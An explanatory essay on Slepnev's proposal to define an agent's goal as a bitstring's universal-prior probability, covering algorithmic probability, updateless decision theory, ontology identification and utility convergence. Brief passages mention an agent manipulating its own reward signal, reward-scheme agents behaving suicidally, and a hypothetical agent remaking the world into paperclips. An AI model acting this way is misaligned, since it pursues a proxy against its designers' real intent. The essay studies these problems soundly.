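# Goals defined as universal-prior probabilities of bitstrings, and how they could refer to the real world

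## The universal prior, updateless agents and the proposal

To give an artificial agent a goal, a designer usually writes a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. A goal that concerns people or paperclips needs a description of the world in which a person or a paperclip can be identified. Nobody yet has the final physics of our world, let alone a procedure for finding people in it. In December 2011, Vladimir Slepnev suggested a way around this problem in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a short post on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, an account of how an agent should choose.

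In Slepnev's proposal, the designer picks a bitstring, a finite sequence of 0s and 1s. The agent's goal refers only to the probability of that string under the universal prior, a distribution over all finite strings that mathematicians developed in the 1960s and 1970s, largely for prediction. The goal's definition includes no physics, but Slepnev argued that an updateless agent would still rearrange physical matter to change that probability. The claim sounds odd, and judging it requires some knowledge of both the prior and the decision theory.

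### Probabilities from random programs

*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) starts with a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce this string with probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as any other string of that length. Yet anyone who saw it would guess that a simple process had printed it. The universal prior formalizes this guess by using coin flips to choose a program instead of choosing the output directly.

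Take a universal Turing machine U, that is, a computer that can run any program and so imitate any other computer. Feed it fair coin flips as input. It reads them one at a time until it has a complete program, then runs that program. The input consists of 0s and 1s only, with no extra symbol to mark the end, so the machine can tell where a program stops only if no program is the beginning of a longer one. A set of programs with this property is prefix-free. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Adding up the chances of all the programs that halt with output x gives the universal prior:

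m(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p with U(p) = x.

Here is a toy machine with only five programs, which is far too small to be universal. Any run of coin flips begins with exactly one of the five.

| Program | Chance | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | prints 1111 and halts |
| 01 | 1/4 | prints 0110 and halts |
| 10 | 1/4 | runs for ever and prints nothing |
| 110 | 1/8 | prints 0110 and halts |
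| 111 | 1/8 | prints 0110 and halts |

One two-bit program prints 1111, so m(1111) = 1/4. One two-bit program and two three-bit programs print 0110, so m(0110) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. The shortest program for each string has two bits, but 0110 is twice as probable because m sums over all the programs that print a string, not only the shortest.

The length of the shortest program that outputs x is the description length K(x), also called Kolmogorov complexity. Since the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum, m(x) can never be less than 2^(−K(x)). Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 adds that it can't be much more either:

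−log2 m(x) = K(x) + O(1).

The O(1) stands for a gap that stays below some fixed number of bits for every string. On the toy machine, the gap is zero bits for 1111 and one bit for 0110. Long programs, however many there are, therefore cannot make m(x) high unless x also has a reasonably short program.

Hutter and colleagues describe the definition as combining two old principles. Every string has at least one program, so every string gets some probability, in the spirit of Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations that fit the data. Strings with short programs get the most probability, which is a form of Occam's razor. The word "universal" refers to another theorem of Levin's. If q is any other assignment of probabilities to strings that a program can approximate from below, then m(x) is at least q(x) times 2^(−K(q)), up to a constant factor, where K(q) is the description length of q. So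 if a process with a short description often produces a certain string, the universal prior also gives that string a substantial probability.

### What nobody can compute, and what depends on the machine

No program computes m(x) exactly. Suppose an observer who has not seen the table runs all five toy programs in parallel, and program 01 halts after ten steps, 110 after a thousand and 111 after a million. The observer's estimate of m(0110) rises from 1/4 to 3/8 to 1/2. It never falls, because a program that has halted stays halted. Program 10 keeps running, and the observer cannot rule out by waiting that it will eventually print 0110 too. Turing's halting problem implies that no general method settles such questions for a universal machine. Estimates of m therefore approach the true value from below, but no general test shows how close they are.

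The probabilities do not add up to 1 because some programs never halt. On the toy machine they add up to 3/4, because the flips have a 1/4 chance of selecting program 10, which runs forever. On a universal machine the total is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, Ω. This makes m a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities whose total may be less than 1. Dividing every probability by Ω would make the total 1, but Hutter and colleagues note that this introduces other theoretical weaknesses, and m is usually left unnormalized.

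The choice of U matters too. According to MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability*, changing the universal machine changes m by at most a constant factor. To see why, suppose that a string of c bits makes machine U imitate machine V. Adding those c bits to the front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. The prior for U therefore gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the prior for V gives it. The same argument, using a string that makes V imitate U, gives a bound in the other direction.

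For many purposes a constant factor does no harm. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that predicting a computable sequence with a universal prior produces a number of errors bounded by a multiple of the sequence's description length, and that a different machine changes this number only by a constant. The choice of machine can matter much more for agents that act. The same paper studies AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that learns from rewards and weighs all computable environments by a universal prior. A bad choice of machine can make every course of action look equally good to an AIXI agent with a finite lifetime. Another bad choice makes the agent follow an arbitrary computable policy for as long as the rewards it expects from that policy do not get too close to zero. The paper describes the question of which machine is the natural one as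 wide open.

Their theorems are about AIXI, so they do not transfer directly to an agent whose goal is a statement about m. But a similar worry applies, because two designers who specify the same string but different machines have specified different goals. If the interpreter between the two machines takes 100 bits, for example, their priors may differ by a factor of about 10^30 on a given string. The agent's possible actions may change the probability of the target string by far less than that, so the constant-factor bound allows one action to rank higher under the first machine's prior and another to rank higher under the second's.

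The literature uses "universal prior" for more than one object, which can also cause confusion. Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses M(x), the probability that the output of a random program *begins* with x. The program runs on a monotone machine, which writes its output bit by bit and need never halt. M suits prediction because it yields conditional probabilities. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M of the sequence so far plus a 1, divided by M of the sequence so far.

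The two quantities can differ greatly. A short program that prints 0s forever contributes the same weight to M for a string of ten 0s as for a string of a million, but it contributes nothing to m because it never halts. To count toward m, a program has to print its 0s and then stop at the right place, and for most lengths, specifying that place takes many bits. Slepnev describes the universal prior as a distribution over all finite strings. This fits m but not M, because under M the same program counts toward 0, 00 and 000, so these are not mutually exclusive outcomes. The target string therefore has to be the program's whole output.

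### An agent that chooses for all its copies

The other ingredient, updateless decision theory, predates the proposal by about two years. The computer engineer Wei Dai set it out in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. The theory got its name later.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that knows its own source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai then asks what difference it makes if S returns Y instead of some other output Z, and first answers in terms of abstract computation. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and the rest of its run may depend on Y. The choice of output can also affect a program that never calls S, if that program calls another subroutine that always gives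 the same output as S. Dai calls this second kind of effect a logical consequence, because it depends on a logical relation between two pieces of code and doesn't require causal contact between them.

The physical universe comes in as one more program, one that has S running somewhere inside it. A program of this kind, which computes the whole history of a possible world, is a physics program, and the full record of its states as it runs is its execution history. A designer who knew which physics program was ours could state preferences about its execution history directly. A designer who does not know has to state preferences about every program that ours might be. Hence Dai's general formulation, in which the designer gives the agent

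- a list of programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ that it cares about, and
- a utility function U over lists of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, one history for each program.

If what the designer wants from one program does not depend on what happens in the others, U can be split into a weight for each program and a separate utility for each history, and the weights behave like ordinary probabilities. The general form also allows preferences that cannot be split this way.

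The agent chooses an output using what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each list of execution histories would be if S returned Y on input X. For each output, the agent multiplies these probabilities by the corresponding utilities and adds up the results, then returns the output with the highest total. Dai says that how such a subroutine could work was an open problem, because it has to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts the agent cannot work out. Tyrrell McAllister wrote the scheme out more formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, which also covers Dai's later improvement, UDT1.1. The original version evaluates one output at a time for the input the agent has received, while UDT1.1 evaluates whole policies (tables that pair every possible input with an output), picks the best one, and only then looks up the output for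 the actual input.

Dai's first example, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov called counterfactual mugging, illustrates the word "updateless". If a fair coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, a predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so gives it $10,000. The agent starts with $100 in both cases. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays when asked ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way.

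If the coin lands heads, an agent that first updates on this news sees only a loss of $100 and refuses to pay. Dai's agent pays, because its utility function covers the whole program and so still counts the branch where the coin lands tails. The agent also learns from evidence. In Dai's second example, it predicts the colours of balls drawn one after another from an urn that holds five red and five white, and scores points for accuracy. Choosing the best policy over all the branches at once leads it to state the proportion of red balls left after each draw, as Bayes' rule would recommend.

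Dai went further and suggested that the agent's utility function should range over all mathematical structures, because perhaps they all exist physically, as in the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, or perhaps people simply have preferences about mathematics itself. The agent would then "optimize" whatever parts of mathematics depend logically on its decisions, as far as it can reason about them. Dai offered this as the default setting for a general decision theory.

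Dai named a second major open problem, how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs, and did not claim to have a solution. A commenter on the post wrote that human preferences are somewhere in the structure of human minds but are too large for anyone to state, so programmers cannot type them into the machine that has the reasoning power to act on them.

### The proposal

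Slepnev called Dai's formulation good and general, and asked how anyone could use it to make an agent care about our world while the true physics remains unknown. A utility function over execution histories would have to identify the relevant things in the run of an arbitrary physics program, which looked hard to Slepnev even for paperclips.

His answer was to drop the execution histories from the goal. A designer who prefers certain strings asks the agent to make them more probable under the universal prior. In the simplest case, with one target string x, the utility function is m(x), written out as a mathematical definition. More elaborate goals can combine the probabilities of several strings. In Slepnev's example, the designer chooses a string that describes the shape of a paperclip, types it into a computer, and runs an updateless agent whose goal is to maximise that string's probability,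 perhaps with its output connected to the internet. He expected the agent to remake the world in the image of a paperclip.

The value of m(x) may depend on the agent's output, even though it is a fixed mathematical fact, like the value of pi, that no effort can change. The definition of m(x) sums over all programs, and some of those programs contain the agent. Dai's agent already treats mathematical facts as open when they depend on its own output, so it could treat m(x) the same way. This dependence, as the agent reasons about it when choosing, is called logical control.

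The proposal thus uses the prior in an unusual way. In most applications, a prior gives a reasoner fixed weights for how seriously to take each possible world before any evidence comes in. Slepnev describes his agent as choosing among several possible universal priors instead of starting with a fixed distribution over worlds. The designer also does not have to draw up Dai's list of programs, because the sum includes every program, and so includes our own physics if some program computes it. Dai had meant his theory to extend to universes that no program computes, but a sum over programs has no term for those.

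Slepnev published the post under the handle cousin_it on 23 December 2011, according to GreaterWrong (2011), a mirror of the forum. *Original Research on Less Wrong*, an index of the forum's original contributions, credits it to him by name. The index also lists several of his other pieces on updateless agents from those years, including a model of UDT in which the agent can consult an oracle for the halting problem. In the post, Slepnev thanks Paul Christiano and Gary Drescher for ideas that inspired it. Christiano had written on the forum about how an approximate version of AIXI might behave erratically, and Drescher had described a decision theory of his own there.

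It drew little attention at first (14 points and four comments in the archive's listing). Within the week, one reader responded with his own post, *Ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy*. He had had a similar idea some months earlier, in which an agent controls the digits of Chaitin's constant Ω instead of the prior. It troubled him that the same reasoning seemed to give the agent control over mathematical truths of ever higher complexity. According to the comments there, Christiano saw no problem with that. A commenter in the same thread estimated more cautiously that an AI might have "a tiny bit of control" over the probabilities of certain strings.

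Slepnev did not recommend building such an agent. "The idea is scary because well-meaning people can be tempted to use it", he wrote, thinking of people who would choose a string that stands for human happiness and set an agent to maximise its probability. He thought this might work in the sense that the result could be better than an AI with no regard for people, but it would still lose much of what humans value. In his view, anyone who obtained a powerful mathematical intuition, which Dai's theory assumes but nobody knew how to make, should first solve the problem of friendly AI, which is how to give an AI goals that are actually good for humanity.

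## Why objects are hard to find in an arbitrary physics program

In Dai's formulation, a designer who wants paperclips has to write a detector, a function that reads the execution history of a physics program and returns the number of paperclips in it. The detector has to give sensible answers for every program that might compute our world, and some of the difficulty would remain even if physicists had a complete theory.

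### What the detector has to read

Each state in an execution history is a pattern of bits. In one candidate program, the bits give the positions and velocities of particles. In another, they give the strength of a field at each point in space, or a wave function, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the particles. The true physics may use none of these. A detector for lists of particles returns nonsense when given a wave function. A commenter under Slepnev's post, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, made the same point about bitstrings, noting that the wave function of the particles in a piece of computer memory looks nothing like the string in that memory.

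Knowing the laws of physics would not be enough to work out a program's data format. Two programs can compute the same world from the same laws and still differ in their coordinates, the order in which they store data, and how they compress it.

It is also hard to define a paperclip at this level. People recognise paperclips by how they look, how they bend and what they do to paper, not from a table of amplitudes. A designer could start from a definition such as "a piece of bent steel wire that holds sheets of paper together", but would then need separate detectors for steel, wire and paper.

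### Gliders, and a computer made of gliders

We can take these difficulties one at a time in a toy universe with known physics, such as Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a square grid whose cells are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive and otherwise dies, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) describes the glider, a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

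If the program stores the grid row by row, and the designer knows this, a glider detector is short. A glider always fits into a 3×3 square. It has four phases and four directions of travel, which makes sixteen patterns. The detector slides a 5×5 window over the grid and counts the places where the border cells are all dead and the middle 3×3 square matches one of the sixteen patterns.

Another program could store the same cells in a different order. For example, if the cells of a 5×5 patch containing one glider are numbered from 0 to 24, the program could store the content of cell i at memory location 7i mod 25.

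| Storage | Contents of memory |
|---|---|
| Row by row | 00000 00100 00010 01110 00000 |
| Shuffled | 01000 00000 00100 01001 00001 |

The second program undoes the shuffle before each step, applies the rules and shuffles the result again, so it computes the same history. But the window detector finds no glider in the shuffled result. Trying every order is hopeless, because even this tiny patch has about 1.6 × 10^25 possible orders.

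A better detector could work out which bits influence which. In Life, a cell's next state depends only on the cell itself and its eight neighbours, so the detector can use the pattern of influence to tell which cells are adjacent and rebuild the grid. But this works only if the designer knows the physics, here Life, and knows that the program keeps one bit per cell. It fails if the program compresses or encrypts the grid.

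Finding a computer's memory is even harder. Gliders can carry data. *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability* (2022) describes a train of gliders as a stream of digital information, with glider collisions serving as AND, OR and NOT gates. The logic gates in *Implementation of Logical Functions in the Game of Life* use a "gun", a pattern that emits a new glider every 30 steps. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so the gliders in such a stream are 7.5 cells apart, and an engineer can use a glider to represent 1 and a gap where a glider would have been to represent 0. People have built Turing machines in Life out of parts like these.

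The glider detector still works on such a machine, but the designer can't learn what is in memory just by counting gliders. To read the memory, the designer needs to know which gliders belong to it and which to the wiring, when in the cycle to read them, whether a glider means 1 or 0, and the order of the bits. Another commenter under Slepnev's post suggested trying this by opening the ready-made computer in Golly, a program for running Life, letting it run for a while, and then trying to extract the contents of its memory with a hex editor, a tool that displays raw data.

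Whoever built the computer can answer these questions from the design. *Emergence Explained* points out that the rules of Life only switch cells on and off. To show that a pattern simulates a Turing machine, an engineer first proves that an abstract design made of gliders and their interactions does so, then shows that the design can run on the grid. A detector given an unfamiliar history would have to recover the design from the cells.

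The physics may also contain a simulation with objects of its own. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) presents a Life circuit that simulates Life, with a formal proof that the simulation is correct. A glider in the simulated grid consists of states of circuitry in the outer grid, so the window detector misses it. The designer has to decide in advance whether such a glider counts. The same decision arises for other simulated automata, since Life can emulate every other two-dimensional cellular automaton, according to *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018).

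### If any decoding is allowed

The test becomes far too permissive if a designer loosens it so that a history contains a paperclip whenever *some* way of decoding its states yields one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in *Representation and Reality* (1988), in an argument about minds. He claimed that if having a mind only requires running the right computation, then a rock has one, because every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for passing between them).

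Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s1 be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Define a as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "in s2, s4 or s6". Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. A longer list of such definitions would match the rock to any other automaton, and a similar list could match it to the history of a paperclip factory.

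Chalmers objects that the rock lacks the right dispositions. Putnam's table covers only a single run, from 12:00 to 12:07. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to pass from a to b reliably, even if its surroundings had been slightly different. It would also have to obey the automaton's rules for states that never came up in that run.

He then shows that the objection is easier to meet than it looks. The system needs only a clock, which steps through a fixed sequence of states whatever else happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position provides a separate copy of the clock's sequence. The first copy can be matched to one run of the automaton, the second to a run from a state that the first never reached, and so on until every state has a match. The system then satisfies all the required conditionals, for any automaton without inputs.

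Using automata with inputs rules out the rock, but it still lets a physical system count as implementing too many automata. Chalmers gives the example of a device that outputs 0 for every input. If the device has a dial and a record of its past inputs, it also implements an automaton that tests each input for primality and outputs 0 regardless of the result.

His remedy is to require structure inside each state. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, like the cells of a Life grid. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules prescribe. Far fewer systems pass this test. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, did not accept the appeal to what would have happened, and defended the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of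 an automaton, meaning the sequence of states it goes through on one run. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a different objection to Putnam's table. It argues that by the same method the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on "implement" any Turing machine, with step N matched to the number N, and that such a mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

An execution history is itself a trace. To apply Chalmers's test, the designer would have to restart the physics program from altered states and see what follows, so the history alone is not enough. The test also takes for granted that someone can tell what a separate region is, which is exactly what a shuffled memory hides. (Some later proposals admit all decodings and give the complicated ones little weight.)

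### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Another option is to accept only the decoding that best preserves the structure of a model the designer already understands. De Blanc worked out a small version of this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent's utility function refers to things in that model and the agent switches to a better model, the old goal may no longer have a definite meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

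The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, as AIXI's does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designer cares about the outside world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that world, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

He suggests that the designer write the utility function for one comprehensible model and have a procedure translate it to all the others, ideally before anyone switches the agent on. His models have finitely many hidden states. Let T0^x be the table of transition probabilities in the old model when the agent takes action x, and let A0 be the table of observation probabilities in each state. T1^x and A1 are the corresponding tables for the new model. The procedure searches for maps φ from new states to old ones and φ⁻¹ from old to new. Both may be probabilistic, and despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse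 of φ.

A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action in the new model. The translated states should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation to it. The procedure minimises

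Σx D(T1^x ‖ φ⁻¹ T0^x φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + Σx D(T0^x ‖ φ T1^x φ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1 φ⁻¹),

where Σx adds up the results for all actions. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states to which φ sends it.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five locations. The best result from ten runs of a simple search was this map:

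| New location | Old location under φ |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives utility 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand at old location 2, the same map would give utility 1 to new location 2 and about 0.5 to the middle of the corridor, and it is hard to say whether that is correct.

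De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and agents whose sensors or motors change. A more basic obstacle for the detection problem is that the method requires both models to have the same actions and observations. In the corridor, the observation "right end" identifies the goal location in both the old and new models. A physics program has no such labels. The agent and its sensors are somewhere inside the computation, so a procedure that needs to know where they are must first solve a detection problem.

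### Which concepts can survive translation

MIRI later called the general problem of finding a goal's concepts in a world model *ontology identification*. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set aside the philosophical questions about human values and asked how to score a world by the amount of diamond in it. Diamond has an exact definition as an arrangement of atoms, but the history of the world is given as a Turing machine and a record of the agent's interactions with it. They also asked which kinds of world model allow a goal's concepts to be found at all. Locating atoms may be feasible if the machine computes an atomic model of physics, but much harder if it computes a quantum one.

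Recent work on natural latents answers part of this for a restricted setting. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Each model contains latent variables, quantities that the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent Bob uses.

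The theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2. It also assumes mediation, which means that each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X2 from seeing X1. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that someone could work it out from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone. A latent with both properties is called natural.

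If X1 and X2 each determine Alice's latent, then that latent is information they share. All the information they share passes through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the other direction, Bob can use either X1 or X2 as his latent, since each trivially accounts for the connection between them. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so X1 and X2 must each determine her latent.

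Temperature is the standard example. Two distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which an observer can estimate from either chunk, and given that temperature, the molecules in one chunk are independent of those in the other. In practice such conditions hold only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem tolerates small errors. They take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flip it 1,000 times, note whether heads or tails came up more often, and flip it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

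"Paperclip" and "human" may not be natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given some quantity that each of them fixes. Wentworth and Lorell offer informal evidence that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks seem to contain concepts that people can interpret. But even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and somebody still has to find it. A more serious problem for an arbitrary physics program is that the theorem assumes observables that both parties already share, so the designer would first have to locate X1 and X2 in the execution history. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, cites results on recovering the components that two agents' thoughts have in common, but these have the same limit because their proofs start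 from observable outputs.

### Demski's case against utility over worlds

All these approaches try to connect a goal to a low-level description of the world, but perhaps the goal should not refer to one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, and that people can therefore keep their values when their theory of physics changes radically.

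In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, turned this into an argument against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration, a utility function assigns a number to each such world, and some program can compute this number to any desired accuracy. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, the utility function itself then has to include detectors for both.

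Demski also thinks that the computability requirement excludes reasonable preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history day by day can stop as soon as it finds a press. If the agent never presses the button, the program searches forever, because no finite stretch of history rules out a later press.

As an alternative, he recommends a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values directly to events such as "I press the button tomorrow". These events don't have to be built out of complete worlds. If an event can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, its value must be the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is given the event. The framework treats tables and quarks as equally basic, because the agent infers both from experience.

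The button then causes no problem. Suppose, for example, that the agent assigns probability 1/4 to first pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. Its expected utility starts at 0, falls to about −3.3 after one day without a press, and to −6 after two. The agent can calculate each value without evaluating a whole infinite history.

A reviewer on the forum agreed with Demski that the ontology problem is real but thought the framework offered at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change its values. The reviewer also pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory that addresses the problem and keeps utility functions. On computability, the reviewer imagined a world that picks a program at random and presses the button when that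 program halts. A program can simulate this world day by day, but none can compute the probability that the button ever gets pressed, which is Chaitin's constant.

Slepnev's goal does not fit reductive utility either, because m(x) is uncomputable and is not a property of any single world.

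## Writing the goal, and how an agent's choice can affect it

A designer who gives up on detecting objects in execution histories still has to write down a goal. Besides the single-string goal, Slepnev's post *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* gives a formula for keeping the probabilities of two strings close together, one describing a paperclip and the other a staple. Designers can also extend the single-string goal to a weighted sum over many strings. These goals differ a good deal in what the agent has to know before it can act, though their formulas look similar.

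### Sums and balances

The simplest goal is to maximise m(A), where A is the target string. A designer who cares about several strings can give each string x a weight w(x), positive for good strings and negative for bad ones, and ask the agent to maximise

Σx w(x) m(x).

Since m(x) is the total chance of all the programs that print x, we can regroup this sum by program:

Σx w(x) m(x) = Σp 2^(−|p|) w(U(p)),

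where p runs over the programs that halt. The right-hand side is the expected worth of a random program's output, if a program that never halts is worth nothing. Take the toy machine with five programs, on which m(1111) = 1/4 and m(0110) = 1/2, and suppose that 1111 is worth 4 and 0110 is worth 1. Adding by string gives 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 = 1.5. Adding by program gives 4 × 1/4 for the one program that prints 1111, 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 for the three that print 0110, and 0 for the one that runs forever, which is 1.5 again.

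An agent with this kind of goal maximises expected utility over programs in the ordinary way, as in Dai's case where preferences can be separated by program.

The paperclip-and-staple goal, to minimise |m(A) − m(B)|, can't be split into a weighted sum like this. Suppose one prior has m(A) = 3/16 and m(B) = 1/16, and another has these values the other way round. The gap is 1/8 in both, so the agent is indifferent between them. It strictly prefers a prior halfway between the two, with m(A) = m(B) = 2/16 and no gap. But a weighted sum that gives the first two priors the same value must give the halfway prior that value too, because it is their average, so no choice of weights ranks all three as the agent does. Whether one more staple is good depends on what all the other programs print, and Slepnev offered the goal as an example of preferences that need not look like utility maximisation from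 inside the collection of programs.

The balance goal also depends on how the designer encodes the two objects. If the shortest program for B is 20 bits longer than the shortest program for A, then by the coding theorem m(A) is about a million times m(B), up to a constant factor. An agent told to keep a "healthy balance" would then spend its efforts on staples, although the designer may have had no preference between the two objects. The goal also doesn't require either string to be common, since two tiny matching probabilities satisfy it as well as two large ones.

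### Weights without a ceiling

The probabilities m(x) add up to less than 1, so a weighted sum over a finite list of strings cannot exceed the largest positive weight or fall below the most negative one. The balance goal, written as −|m(A) − m(B)|, always lies between −1 and 0. A sum over infinitely many strings is also bounded if the weights stay within fixed limits. Leike and Hutter's definition of AIXI similarly keeps the total reward finite by keeping every reward between 0 and 1 and discounting future rewards.

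Without an upper limit on the weights, the agent can't use the goal to rank its outputs. Suppose each string's weight is its length. A string of 2^100 zeros then has weight 2^100, and a short program can print it, because the program only has to specify the number 100, which takes seven binary digits and some overhead. Moving to 2^200 zeros multiplies the weight by about 10^30, while the number 200 takes just one more digit than 100. The weight grows far faster than the probability shrinks, so the sum is infinite whatever the agent does.

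In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) proved a more general result of this kind for agents that interact with an unknown environment. His agent gives every computable environment some positive probability, and a program can compute lower bounds on these probabilities. The agent's utility function scores infinite sequences of perceptions and is "computably unbounded": for any amount of utility, a program can find an opening stretch of perceptions that guarantees at least that much. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

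The proof uses a sequence B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that has utility of at least B(n). The lower bound on its probability shrinks only at a computable rate, so infinitely many of these environments contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility. If the utility function is computably unbounded in the negative direction, then by the same argument the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined.

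A designer who wants more paperclips without limit, and so weights each string by the number of paperclips it describes, would face this problem. Capping the weights solves it, but then a very large number of paperclips counts the same as an even larger one.

### What a program that never halts is worth

The regrouped sum gives a value of zero to every program that never halts, and this affects the agent's choices. In ordinary utility theory, subtracting 1 from the utility of every outcome doesn't change the agent's choices. Here it lowers the sum by Ω, the chance that a random program halts, and the agent may have some influence over Ω.

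Suppose the agent controls one program, which will either print a string other than the target or run forever. If the target has weight 1 and all other strings have weight 0, the agent is indifferent between the two outcomes. If the designer subtracts 1 from every weight, giving the target 0 and all other strings −1, the agent will prefer that the program run forever.

The same issue arises for AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the first part of a history and then stop, so some probability is missing. The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of death, and a general utility function must then assign a value to histories that end early. Agents whose rewards are all negative are in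 the same position as the agent with weights of −1, and earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, which the paper cites, found that such agents behave suicidally on this interpretation.

Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. The beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter score a policy with the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the policy's lowest expected utility across the set.

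One of their examples shows how much the interpretation can matter. At each step, an agent can take a reward of 1 safely or try for a reward of 2, with a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends instead. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). If an ended history earns nothing more, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. On the ignorance interpretation, the missing steps get the lowest available reward, which is 1 because the example has no reward of 0. By my arithmetic, always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, more than the 1 from playing safe.

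Their results concern histories that unfold step by step, so they apply to m only by analogy. For a weighted sum over strings, the pessimistic version would give all the missing probability to the string with the lowest weight. On the toy machine, with a weight of 1 on 1111, −1 on 0110 and 0 on everything else, the plain sum is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. Moving the missing 1/4 to 0110 lowers it to −1/2. The two versions agree whenever the lowest weight is 0, as with the goal of maximising m(A). Wyeth and Hutter prove a similar agreement for rewards that are never negative and include 0. They concede that ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism.

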